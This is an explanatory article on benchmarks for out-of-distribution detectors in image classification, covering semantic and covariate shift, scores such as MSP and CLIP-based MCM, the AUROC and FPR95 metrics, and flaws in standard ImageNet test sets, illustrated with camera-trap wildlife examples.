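# Real-World Distribution-Shift Benchmarks for Out-of-Distribution Detectors

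## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. If a picture belongs to none of them, the classifier still returns the class that fits best, often with high confidence. An out-of-distribution detector runs alongside the classifier and decides, for each picture, whether to accept the classifier's answer or withhold it, usually so that a person can check the picture. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters a scene unlike anything in its training data.

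In *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise Africa's "Big Five" (buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino) in pictures from camera traps, which are cameras triggered by passing animals. One use for such a classifier is a device that drives dangerous animals away from farms with a buzzer or an electronic firecracker. But far more than five species walk past a camera in the savanna. A classifier with only these five possible answers would probably label a cheetah "leopard", because their coats look much alike in some light. A longer list of species reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. SpeciesNet, the largest wildlife classifier that Muthivhi and colleagues discuss, covers about 2,000 animals and has no correct label for any others.

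Now suppose a ranger installs a new camera with an infrared flash, and a leopard passes it at night. The picture is grey and grainy. The classifier learned only from colour photographs taken in daylight, so it may well get this one wrong too, even though "leopard" is one of the labels it can give.

### Two kinds of shift

The cheetah is a case of semantic shift, in which the picture shows a class that is not on the classifier's list. The infrared leopard is a case of covariate shift, in which the class is on the list but the image differs from the training images in light, sensor, place, time or style.

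Semantic shift and covariate shift can both be written as changes in probability. Let X stand for the image and Y for its label, and let the training data follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), while the images that arrive after deployment follow P′(X, Y). *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic shift as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), to the extent that new classes appear, and covariate shift as P(X) ≠ P′(X) with the classes unchanged. A dry season that doubles the share of elephants at a waterhole also changes P(Y), but it isn't semantic shift under this definition because it introduces no new class. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) specifies that under covariate shift the rule linking images to labels stays the same, so a leopard photographed in infrared is still labeled a leopard.

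Semantic and covariate shift are less separable than the notation makes them look. Yang and colleagues point out that a shift in P(Y) also shifts P(X), because new animals produce new images. A detector that only measures how unusual a picture looks will therefore react to both the cheetah and the infrared leopard, and its output won't distinguish them. For this reason, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. A picture can lie far along either axis, and an infrared picture of a cheetah lies far along both.

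An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the classes and image conditions that the classifier learned from, or that a user named to it. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it falls outside them. On any reading the daylight leopard is ID and the cheetah is OOD. The infrared leopard fits the classes but not the conditions, and which side it falls on depends on the labelling rule that a benchmark adopts. Most detection research counts it as ID, on the ground that a good classifier ought to recognise it, and the usual name for such pictures is covariate-shifted ID, though some researchers would rather flag them. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, use almost exactly this case: night-time infrared pictures of known species look very unlike daylight training photographs, they write, and a system should still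 not reject them. ("Open-set recognition" is an older name for nearly the same task.)

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which describes a camera-trap alert system, uses "out-of-distribution" more loosely. It reports 90.1% species accuracy on pictures that show known species but come from other datasets. Refusing to answer on these pictures would be a mistake.

### From image to decision

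A detector usually works on what the classifier has already computed. The network turns the pixels into a long vector of numbers, the image's features. A last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits, and the largest logit gives the predicted class. From the features or the logits the detector computes a single number S(x), the detection score. A high score means that the image looks in-distribution; authors whose scores run the other way can flip the sign. The detector then compares the score with a threshold δ:

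accept x if S(x) ≥ δ, otherwise reject x

If the detector accepts the image, the classifier's answer stands.

Common practice is to set the threshold δ so that the detector accepts 95% of a set of known images. The operator then has to send 5% of known animals for review even when nothing has changed. The threshold also depends on which images were used to set it. If those were all daylight photographs and infrared images generally score lower, the same δ will reject far more than 5% of infrared images of leopards.

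Detectors differ mainly in how they compute S. The simplest score in common use comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, who took the classifier's own top confidence. A function called the softmax turns the logits z₁, …, z_K of the K classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

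The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the largest of them:

S_MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

In a made-up example, the Big Five classifier gives a clear image of a leopard logits of 4 for leopard, 1 for lion and 0 for the other three classes, so MSP is 0.91. It gives an image of a cheetah logits of 2.5 for leopard, 1.5 for lion, 0.5 for buffalo and 0 for the other two, so MSP is 0.60. Any threshold between the two values accepts the leopard and rejects the cheetah.

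MSP is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is right. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a small lead in the logits becomes a large lead in the outputs, which must add up to one whether or not the true class is among them. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. MSP is much better at ranking images. In the same experiment, a randomly chosen real digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time, because confidence on real digits was mostly higher still. A detector needs only the ranking and a well-placed threshold, which is why such a crude score has remained the baseline for ten years.

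### Scoring images against class names with CLIP

MSP presupposes a classifier that somebody has trained on labelled pictures of the classes in question. CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), removes that requirement. It consists of two networks, one that encodes images and one that encodes text, and both produce vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million images with their captions, so that an image and its own caption end up pointing in similar directions and an image and a stranger's caption do not. The measure of agreement is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

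cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

To classify a picture, a user puts each class name into a short prompt, such as "a photo of a leopard", encodes the prompts once, and picks the one whose vector is closest to the picture's. The user can change the list of classes by typing different prompts. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, a survey of detectors built on vision-language models, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) call a method zero-shot if it uses no images of the known classes, and few-shot if it uses a few per class, commonly one to 16.

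CLIP also changes what "out-of-distribution" can mean. Its training captions very probably mentioned many cheetahs, so a cheetah is hardly new to the model. Miyai and colleagues explain that, for CLIP-based detectors, an image is OOD if it belongs to none of the class names the user supplied, regardless of what was in CLIP's training data. This defines semantic shift but not covariate shift, because a zero-shot detector has no daylight training set to compare the infrared leopard with. "Changed conditions" can only mean conditions unlike those of some reference set that the benchmark's makers chose.

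The simplest CLIP-based score is Maximum Concept Matching, or MCM, from Ming, Cai and colleagues, in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. Write sᵢ(x) for the cosine similarity between the image x and the prompt for class i. MCM puts these similarities where MSP has logits and divides them by a constant τ, the temperature:

S_MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x)/τ)

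Here is the calculation for three class names. The similarities are invented but realistic in size, since CLIP's image-text similarities are small and close together.

| Image | leopard | lion | buffalo | MCM, τ = 1 | MCM, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard by day | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.350 | 0.997 |
| Cheetah by day | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.342 | 0.946 |

For the leopard at τ = 1, the three exponentials are 1.310, 1.234 and 1.197, and dividing the first by their sum gives 0.350. Both animals match "leopard" with a similarity of 0.27, so the top similarity alone could not separate them. MCM can, because the cheetah's similarities are closer together, with "lion" and "buffalo" matching it almost as well as "leopard" does.

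The temperature τ determines which differences between similarities most affect the score. When τ is large compared with these differences, the score is approximately (1/K) × (1 + (s_max − s̄)/τ), where s̄ is the average similarity over the K classes. MCM then ranks images by how far the best match exceeds the average. With three classes, the lowest possible score is 1/3, which is why the values at τ = 1 are all just above it. When τ is very small, the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the best match and the runner-up. The two settings lead to the same conclusion about the leopard and the cheetah above, but they can differ on other images. Ming and colleagues use τ = 1 for detection. For classification, CLIP multiplies the similarities by 100, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note, which is equivalent to τ = 0.01.

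How much the softmax adds depends on the task. Ming and colleagues compared detectors on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with thresholds set to accept 95% of the known images. A detector using only the top similarity accepted 69% of the unknown images, while MCM accepted 43%. On easy tasks, such as telling cars from landscapes, the softmax made almost no difference. According to Ming and colleagues, the softmax helps here because CLIP's similarities are nearly uniform, so exaggerating their differences a little is useful. It is unhelpful in ordinary classifiers because training already pushes one logit far above the rest, and the exponential exaggerates that lead. Many later CLIP-based detectors build on MCM, adding learned prompts or extra "negative" labels.

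### AUROC and FPR95

To test a detector, a researcher scores a set of ID images and a set of OOD images and measures how well the scores separate the two sets. Researchers usually treat ID as the positive class, so the true positive rate is the share of ID images that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD images that it accepts. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and the AUROC is the area under that curve.

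The area has a plainer reading, which Hendrycks and Gimpel give alongside the definition: AUROC is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Guessing yields 50% and perfect separation 100%. One can compute it by counting pairs. Suppose four ID images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four OOD images score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The images at 0.9 and 0.8 each beat all four OOD images. The one at 0.6 beats three, and the one at 0.4 beats two. That makes 13 wins in 16 pairs, an AUROC of 81%. (A tie would count as half a win.)

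AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a working detector uses only one. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. A lower FPR95 is better. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) defined it in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) repeats the definition almost word for word. With only four ID images, the detector has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to 0.4. The OOD images at 0.7 and 0.5 pass, and FPR95 is 50%.

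AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. On ImageNet-1k, MCM with a mid-sized CLIP model averages an AUROC of 91%, which seems close to solved, but its average FPR95 is 43%, which is still high. FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, because they determine how far the threshold must fall. A few hard images of known animals can therefore raise it sharply, and covariate shift tends to produce such images.

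Neither metric depends on how rare unknown animals are. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show unlisted species, a detector with an FPR95 of 20% catches eight of them but also rejects about 50 of the 990 pictures of known animals. A ranger who checks the rejects therefore finds about six familiar animals for every new one. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about such imbalances and also reported precision-recall figures, but nearly every comparison of detectors leads with AUROC and FPR95.

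Both metrics depend on which images the benchmark counts as ID and which as OOD. If the ID image that scored 0.4 in the earlier example were the infrared leopard, moving it to the OOD side could change both metrics, even though the detector and all eight scores would stay the same.

| Place of the infrared leopard | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the ID images | 13 of 16 pairs, 81% | 2 of 4, 50% |
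| Left out | 11 of 12 pairs, 92% | 1 of 4, 25% |
| Among the OOD images | 14 of 15 pairs, 93% | 1 of 5, 20% |

Published results also depend on which classes are known and which are unknown. Ming and colleagues ran MCM with one CLIP model on the same four collections of unknown images while varying the list of known classes. The average FPR95 was 0.33% with ten known ImageNet classes, 33% with 100, and 43% with all 1,000. When they kept the ten known classes but replaced the unknown images with images from 20 classes chosen to resemble the known ones, such as wolves to resemble dogs, FPR95 rose from 0.33% to 5%.

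The wildlife studies differ even in which species they treat as unknown. Muthivhi and colleagues put wildebeest and hippo among the OOD animals, and for MSP they report AUROCs from 52% to 74%, depending on the network that supplied the features. Huo and colleagues, a team with the same four members, list both species among their ten known African classes and report 93% for the same score. Part of the gap probably comes from their newer feature network rather than from the class lists. Huo and colleagues also removed very dark and very bright pictures before testing, so their 93% leaves out the darkest night-time photographs of known animals, which are among the pictures most likely to set off a false alarm.

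## Why do the standard benchmarks understate the shift a deployed detector meets?

Most published comparisons of detectors for ordinary photographs follow one protocol. Researchers take a classifier trained on ImageNet-1k's 1.2 million training images of 1,000 classes. As ID images, they use ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which show the same classes but were not used to train it. As OOD images, they use images from other public collections, keeping only those that are supposed to show none of the 1,000 classes. They report AUROC and FPR95 for each collection, usually with an average.

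Five image collections recur in the standard benchmarks, and *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) describes four of them. iNaturalist has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species, Places has 9,822 images of 50 kinds of scene, Textures has 5,640 images of 47 surface patterns, and OpenImage-O has 17,632 varied images that human labellers judged to contain no ImageNet classes. The fifth, SUN, is another collection of scenes. Ming and colleagues used all of these except OpenImage-O, so the average FPR95 they report for MCM measures how often it accepted plants, scenes and patterns. For the Big Five classifier, the same protocol would compare additional daylight pictures from the old cameras with photographs of orchids, kitchens and woven cloth.

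### False alarms that the protocol cannot record

ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each class and had people check the results. They collected both the training and validation images this way, so the two sets have similar framing, lighting and quality as well as the same subjects. The usual threshold is set so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of the validation images. The standard protocol includes no pictures of known classes taken under new conditions, so if a new infrared camera would raise that rate to 40%, the test results would not show it.

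In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) give an idea of how large the missing error can be. They set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of a set of unknown objects, then counted how many correctly classified images of known classes it also rejected. They did this for ordinary ImageNet photographs, for digitally corrupted copies (ImageNet-C), and for drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R).

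| Detector | Ordinary photographs rejected | Corrupted copies rejected | Renditions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18% | 54% | 42% |
| Energy | 19% | 67% | 61% |
| ViM | 22% | 85% | 69% |
| KNN | 58% | 92% | 83% |

Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials. KNN measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest training images. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from the patterns in the training images' features.

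The classifier had labeled all of these images correctly, so every rejection discarded a correct answer. MSP and Energy look equally good on ordinary photographs, but on corrupted copies Energy rejects two thirds of the correct answers and MSP about half. A tattoo of a lion is a more drastic shift than most that a camera trap will encounter, so the last two columns do not predict rates in the field. They do show that a low false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs, the only kind the usual protocol covers, does not reliably predict the rate on other kinds of images.

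### Reacting to the collection rather than the class

The OOD images differ from the ID images in photographic style as well as class, because different people assembled the collections for different purposes. Textures images often show a surface that fills the frame, and iNaturalist images are typically close-ups taken by naturalists, whereas ImageNet photographs tend to show an object in its surroundings. A detector that responds only to these differences in style can still get a high AUROC.

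To separate the two, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky looked for unknown classes inside ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection of which ImageNet-1k is a part. Both went through the same collection process, so an unknown object from ImageNet-21K should resemble an ImageNet-1k photograph in everything but its subject. The classes are entries in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. From the ImageNet-21K classes the team removed:

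- every ImageNet-1k class and all entries above or below it in the tree, since a picture filed under "frozen dessert" may well show ice cream;
- everything below "organism", where the tree is unreliable ("herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the tree does not connect the two);
- classes that a classifier might treat as further examples of something it knows, as a classifier of dogs and vehicles might treat a cat as one more animal;
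- classes that people cannot tell apart in a photograph, such as viola and violin.

The final selection by hand took 20 hours, and a last review took six more. The result, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky then compared detectors on OpenImage-O and on ImageNet-OOD, with ImageNet-1k as the known classes both times. These are AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks:

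| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |

Max-Logit uses the largest logit without applying the softmax. ASH deletes most of the network's late activations before computing the logits. On OpenImage-O, these newer detectors beat MSP by three to six points. On ImageNet-OOD, that lead almost disappears, and none of the nine detectors in the study improved on MSP by a full point. Some of the lost lead may be due to which objects remained after the selection, but much of it most likely came from how the OpenImage-O pictures look.

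A more direct test compared how the detectors respond to the two kinds of shift when both are about equally large. The team sorted the images of ImageNet-R (known classes, unusual look) and ImageNet-OOD (unknown classes, familiar look) into 100 groups each by distance from the nearest ImageNet-1k image, as measured by a separate network trained on other pictures without labels. At similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct (which caps unusually large activations) flagged the renditions of known classes more readily than the photographs of unknown ones. For Energy, the line fitted to the renditions starts at an AUROC of about 86%, and the line fitted to the unknown classes starts at about 77%. For MSP, the difference between the two lines was not statistically significant.

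Even a small change can have this effect. A ResNet-50 classifier recognised an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and every detector scored the picture higher than at least 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. When the team zoomed in on the bird, the classifier was still 98% confident, and MSP still scored the picture higher than 95% of those images. But Energy scored it higher than only 84% of them, and ViM and ReAct higher than only about 61%.

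The effect is stronger when images of known classes with an unusual look are compared directly with images of unknown classes. With sketches of known classes as the ID images and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD images, MSP had an AUROC of 46% and KNN only 26%, meaning that KNN gave the sketch a lower score than the unknown object about three times out of four. If infrared affected such a detector as much as sketching does, it would be more likely to send the infrared leopard for review than an unlisted animal in daylight. The sketch results don't show whether infrared has that large an effect. ImageNet-OOD also excludes all organisms, so it can't test whether a detector would catch an unlisted animal such as a cheetah.

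### Known objects among the unknown images

The protocol assumes that no OOD image shows a known class, even in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this by eye in 400 random images from each of a dozen OOD sets, leaving out unclear cases, but they did not check SUN.

| OOD set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
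| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Species contains wildlife and fungus photographs, and ImageNet-O contains ImageNet-21K images that fooled an earlier classifier. Some of the errors come from categories that overlap with ImageNet classes. Places has a class "hayfield" although ImageNet has "hay", and the underwater scenes often show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are also ImageNet classes. Other errors come from individual pictures that happen to show an ImageNet object, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in the "striped" section of Textures.

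Mislabelled images lower the scores of good detectors the most. One of the OOD images shows a flying fox with oranges behind it. A strong classifier identified the oranges, which are a known class, with high confidence, so the protocol recorded a false acceptance. A weaker one classified the animal as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images from their sample of Places, the FPR95 fell by 20 points for MSP and by 26 for the Mahalanobis detector, which measures the distance from an image's features to the average for each class.

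Unlike the other three, this fault makes detectors look worse than they are. The errors don't necessarily cancel out, because their sizes vary with the OOD set and the detector.

To get a clean test, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image, using a classifier's top five predictions as a reminder of the 1,000 class names, and discarded anything doubtful. Even their best detector failed badly on some classes. It accepted as in-distribution 98% of the pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier mostly labelled as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which the classifier labelled as bagels. Current networks can recognise the fur seals, since a classifier that had "fur seal" among its classes labelled 92% of them correctly.

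NINCO also includes synthetic images that any detector should reject, such as plain black, white or grey frames. A blocked lens or broken sensor could produce such frames, which the usual OOD sets do not contain. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the images. Mahalanobis and ViM, both strong on natural photographs, each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one network, Mahalanobis accepted every black frame.

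NINCO is less successful at removing style differences. Its images come mostly from iNaturalist, with others from food photography, Flickr and elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky argue that such sources can bring back the style differences that ImageNet-OOD was meant to exclude.

### Unknown classes that are too easy

Telling an orchid from 1,000 mostly unrelated classes is fairly easy for a detector, and scores on such tests are now mostly high. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional benchmarks as saturated, meaning they no longer separate one recent method from another. The nine CLIP-based detectors in the paper all scored between 90% and 95% on the easy sets, but between 60% and 83% on harder ones.

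One of the harder sets is SSB-hard, from the Semantic Shift Benchmark that Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Open-Set Recognition*. They defined the distance between two classes as the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree, and gave each candidate class c from ImageNet-21K a total distance from the known classes:

D(c) = Σₖ d(c, k), summed over the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes k

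Vaze and colleagues made the 1,000 closest candidate classes the hard set and 1,000 distant ones the easy set, with 50,000 images in each. A detector based on the largest logit had an AUROC of 79% on the easy set and 73% on the hard one. Similarity mattered far more than the number of unknown classes. When they increased that number from 1,000 to 10,000 with randomly chosen classes, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points.

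The total distance is a rough measure of difficulty. It favours classes in crowded parts of the tree, and a class very similar to one known class can still count as distant if it is far from the other 999. The audit also makes the scores hard to interpret, because part of SSB-hard's apparent difficulty comes from bad labelling. If 42% of its images really show known classes, a perfect detector that scored them like any other known image would have an AUROC of only about 79% (58% of the images at 100%, the rest at 50%).

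The same benchmark includes a bird test that is closer to the example of the leopard and the cheetah. Vaze and colleagues trained a network on 100 bird species and grouped the unknown species by how many labelled features, such as bill shape and breast colour, they shared with the known ones. AUROC fell from 88% for the less similar species to 79% for the more similar ones.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, doubt that a line between known and unknown exists. They compare the problem to the Sorites paradox, in which a heap of sand loses one grain at a time, but no single loss makes it stop being a heap. Similarly, there is no obvious point at which an image becomes different enough to count as OOD. They instead graded 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images by how far each one is from ImageNet-1k, once in meaning and once in appearance.

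The method relies on CLIP. Long and colleagues composed short texts from a class name and a description of style, and encoded them as vectors. They then learned a matrix W that acts as a rotation of CLIP's space, so that the first half of each rotated vector represents the class and the second half represents the style. For the first half, training reduces the quantity

dist(text, same class in another style) − dist(text, another class in the same style) + α

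where dist is one minus the cosine similarity and α is a fixed margin. The second half has the opposite task. CLIP's image vectors share that space, so the matrix splits them too. The distance from an image to its tenth-nearest ImageNet-1k image, measured in each half, then gives its two grades. The split is good but not perfect. Classifying ImageNet with the class half alone gave 67% accuracy, against 70% with the full vector. The style half gave 7%, where guessing would give 0.1%.

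The images fall into 64 groups, one for each combination of eight levels of semantic shift and eight levels of covariate shift. Most detectors' AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest level of semantic shift to the highest. MSP's AUROC rose 5.6 points with each level of semantic shift and fell about two points with each level of covariate shift. Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift is the main influence on whether a detector succeeds, which seems to contradict the ImageNet-OOD study.

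The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they changed the style of different images. Long and colleagues changed only the unknown images and kept ordinary ImageNet photographs as the known ones, so their experiment could not produce the false alarms that ImageNet-OOD reports when sketches are the known images. Their slopes for style and meaning are also not strictly comparable, because a step of style and a step of meaning may differ in size. ImageNet-21K also contains few extreme styles. When Long and colleagues generated images in 51 styles, including paper cuttings and pixel art, stronger styles made unknown images easier for several detectors to reject. Mahalanobis gained 2.9 points per level of style, slightly more than its 2.7 per level of meaning.

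The grades show that a single AUROC for "unknown classes" averages over cases that can differ by 40 points, and that a benchmark's makers can change it substantially through their choice of classes. The grades pose a further problem for CLIP-based detectors, because CLIP would both assign the grades and be part of the detectors being tested.

### What OpenOOD v1.5 added

By 2023, results from different detector papers were hard to compare. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, looked at more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Some researchers had tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they used for testing. OpenOOD v1.5 provides a shared set of images and code for about 40 methods, and sets aside separate OOD images for tuning. It puts SSB-hard and NINCO in a near-OOD group and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O in a far-OOD group.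 For ImageNet, the grouping is based on how difficult each set was for detectors, because "near" is hard to define across 1,000 varied classes.

The extra difficulty is plain. With a ResNet-50, ASH had an AUROC of 96% on the far group and 78% on the near group.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a full-spectrum evaluation, in which the detector has to accept known classes even when they look different. They kept the unknown images as they were and added shifted images to the known side: 10,000 from ImageNet-C, 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of ImageNet-style photographs. These were the AUROCs before and after, again with a ResNet-50:

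| Detector | Near-OOD | Near-OOD, shifted ID added | Far-OOD | Far-OOD, shifted ID added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76% | 61% | 85% | 72% |
| GradNorm | 73% | 63% | 90% | 83% |
| SHE | 74% | 61% | 91% | 83% |

GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored template for each class. Most methods lost more than ten points on the near group. MOS, which trains the classifier on groups of related classes, lost the least, falling from 73% to 66%. Training on altered copies of images also helped. One such scheme, AugMix, brought SHE back up from 61% to 70%.

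Since the unknown images stayed the same, the whole drop comes from lower scores on the known classes. The size of the drop depends on the mix of added images, and 30,000 of the 50,000 are renditions. The classifier's accuracy on all the known images together fell from 76% to 54%, which implies that it classified only about 35% of the added ones correctly. The classifier was therefore wrong about many of the images that the detectors rejected, and researchers disagree about whether those rejections are mistakes.

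### Why corrupting a photograph is only a partial answer

Of the three added collections, ImageNet-C comes closest to what happens to a camera's images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression, at five strengths each. Researchers can compare the same picture with and without the damage and increase the strength in steps, all without taking new photographs.

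Each corrupted image starts from a photograph that was usually taken in enough light and that somebody thought worth putting on the web. Darkening the file lowers its pixel values, but when the scene itself is dark, the sensor collects little light, noise hides fine detail, and the camera may lengthen the exposure, which blurs a walking leopard. Software can imitate some of these effects if its author thinks of them, but it cannot recover information that the camera never recorded. For example, a colour photograph does not contain the amount of infrared light that a leopard's coat would reflect, or the shadows that a flash would cast from another angle.

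Artificial corruptions also leave traces that detectors may respond to for the wrong reasons. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested several detectors on ResNet-50 networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so no image is more familiar to it than any other and AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but on ImageNet-C the detectors tended to flag blurred images as OOD and accept noisy ones as ID. Real blur and noise could well have a similar effect, but they seldom appear separately and at fixed strengths in camera images, so an average over the 15 corruptions may not carry over to real images taken at night.

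ImageNet-R mostly replaces photographs with other media, and ImageNet-V2 repeats ImageNet's way of collecting images. Neither deliberately varies the light or camera settings while keeping the object the same.

### The case for the standard sets

The standard sets are still useful. The images and trained classifiers are free to download, and a researcher with a new idea can have a result within a day. The sets also allow comparison with years of earlier work. They make sense as a first test, because a detector that cannot separate ImageNet from photographs of wallpaper is unlikely to do better on lookalike species at night.

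The OpenOOD results partly support this last point. Across methods on ImageNet, AUROC on the near group rises roughly in line with AUROC on the far group, so work on the easy sets has been useful. The easy sets also expose methods that fail outright. RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of a network's features, had an AUROC of only 54% on the far group and 51% on the near group with a ResNet-50.

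The easy sets are much less reliable for choosing among detectors that pass. ViM beats MSP by 93% to 85% on the far group but loses by 72% to 76% on the near group. Someone choosing between them based on iNaturalist and Textures would pick ViM, which is worse at detecting lookalikes. The table of rejected correct answers suggests that ViM would also raise more false alarms once conditions changed.

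Researchers can replace the contaminated sets with little effort. Selecting and reviewing the images in ImageNet-OOD by hand took 26 hours, but nobody needs to repeat that work, and the dataset is as easy to download as Places. Researchers have begun to switch. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, describes both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its datasets. But cleaner and harder OOD images improve only the OOD side of the test. Unless researchers also add shifted images of known classes, they still measure the false-alarm rate on photographs from the same source as the training data.

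## Should a detector accept a familiar object seen in unfamiliar conditions?

A benchmark that includes shifted images of known classes, such as an infrared photo of a leopard, needs a rule for what a detector should do with them. Some researchers want the detector to accept all of these images, some want it to flag all of them, and others want it to accept only those that the classifier gets right. The rule determines which responses count as correct, so changing it can change which detector scores best.

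### Accept every known class

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a detector should accept every familiar object seen in unfamiliar conditions. They reason that machine learning aims at models that work beyond their training data, and that a benchmark contradicts this aim if it treats a change of style as grounds for rejection. In their full-spectrum evaluation, a detector should accept two groups of test images, ordinary ID and covariate-shifted ID, and reject two others, near-OOD and far-OOD.

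One of their benchmarks uses a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of clean handwritten digits. The detector should accept 10,000 more MNIST digits, 9,298 digits from another handwriting collection (USPS) and 26,032 house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN). The sets it should reject include notMNIST, which contains letters on a plain background much like MNIST's. When the only digits in the test were from MNIST, MSP separated them from the letters with an AUROC of 89%. Adding the other digits lowered its AUROC to 33%, meaning it rated a random letter as more familiar than a random digit about two times in three.

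Yang, Zhou and Liu also built a score that uses only style, measured by the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer. These statistics capture properties like contrast and texture but very little about which digit the picture shows. On the test without shifted digits, the score reached about 99.8% or more on all six unknown sets and beat every proper detector on average.

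Their own detector, SEM, tries to subtract the style. Let x be the features from the network's last layer, which mix class and style, and let xₙ be the first-layer statistics. If class and style are independent, p(x) is the product of a class part and a style part, and dividing by p(xₙ) leaves only the class:

S_SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

With the shifted digits included, SEM's AUROC against the letters was 97%. Without them, its AUROC for separating digits from surface textures was only 77%, compared with 99% for MSP, because style helps distinguish a digit from cloth. The assumption that style is independent of class is also doubtful in the field. Species that are active at night appear mostly in infrared on camera traps, so an image's style carries information about its class.

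Other benchmarks have since adopted the rule. Zhang and colleagues, whose full-spectrum results on ImageNet appear above, justify it by saying that a blurry dog is still a dog, and Noda and colleagues apply it to CLIP-based detectors. The rule also applies in medicine, where a diagnostic system that rejected every X-ray from another hospital's machine would be of little use. Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a network to find COVID-19 in chest X-rays from the Valencia region and counted X-rays from other sources, including a hospital in Hannover, as known.

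### Flag every change of conditions

A radiologist might still want to know that a scan came from a different machine. Gokhale, Feinglass and Yang (2022) take roughly this position in *Covariate Shift Detection via Domain Interpolation Sensitivity*. They agree that classifiers should generalise, but they think accuracy on new kinds of images can't be the only criterion. They think a system should also indicate when an image comes from a domain it did not train on, particularly where accuracy is low. Under this rule, the infrared leopard counts as OOD, as does every other picture from the infrared camera.

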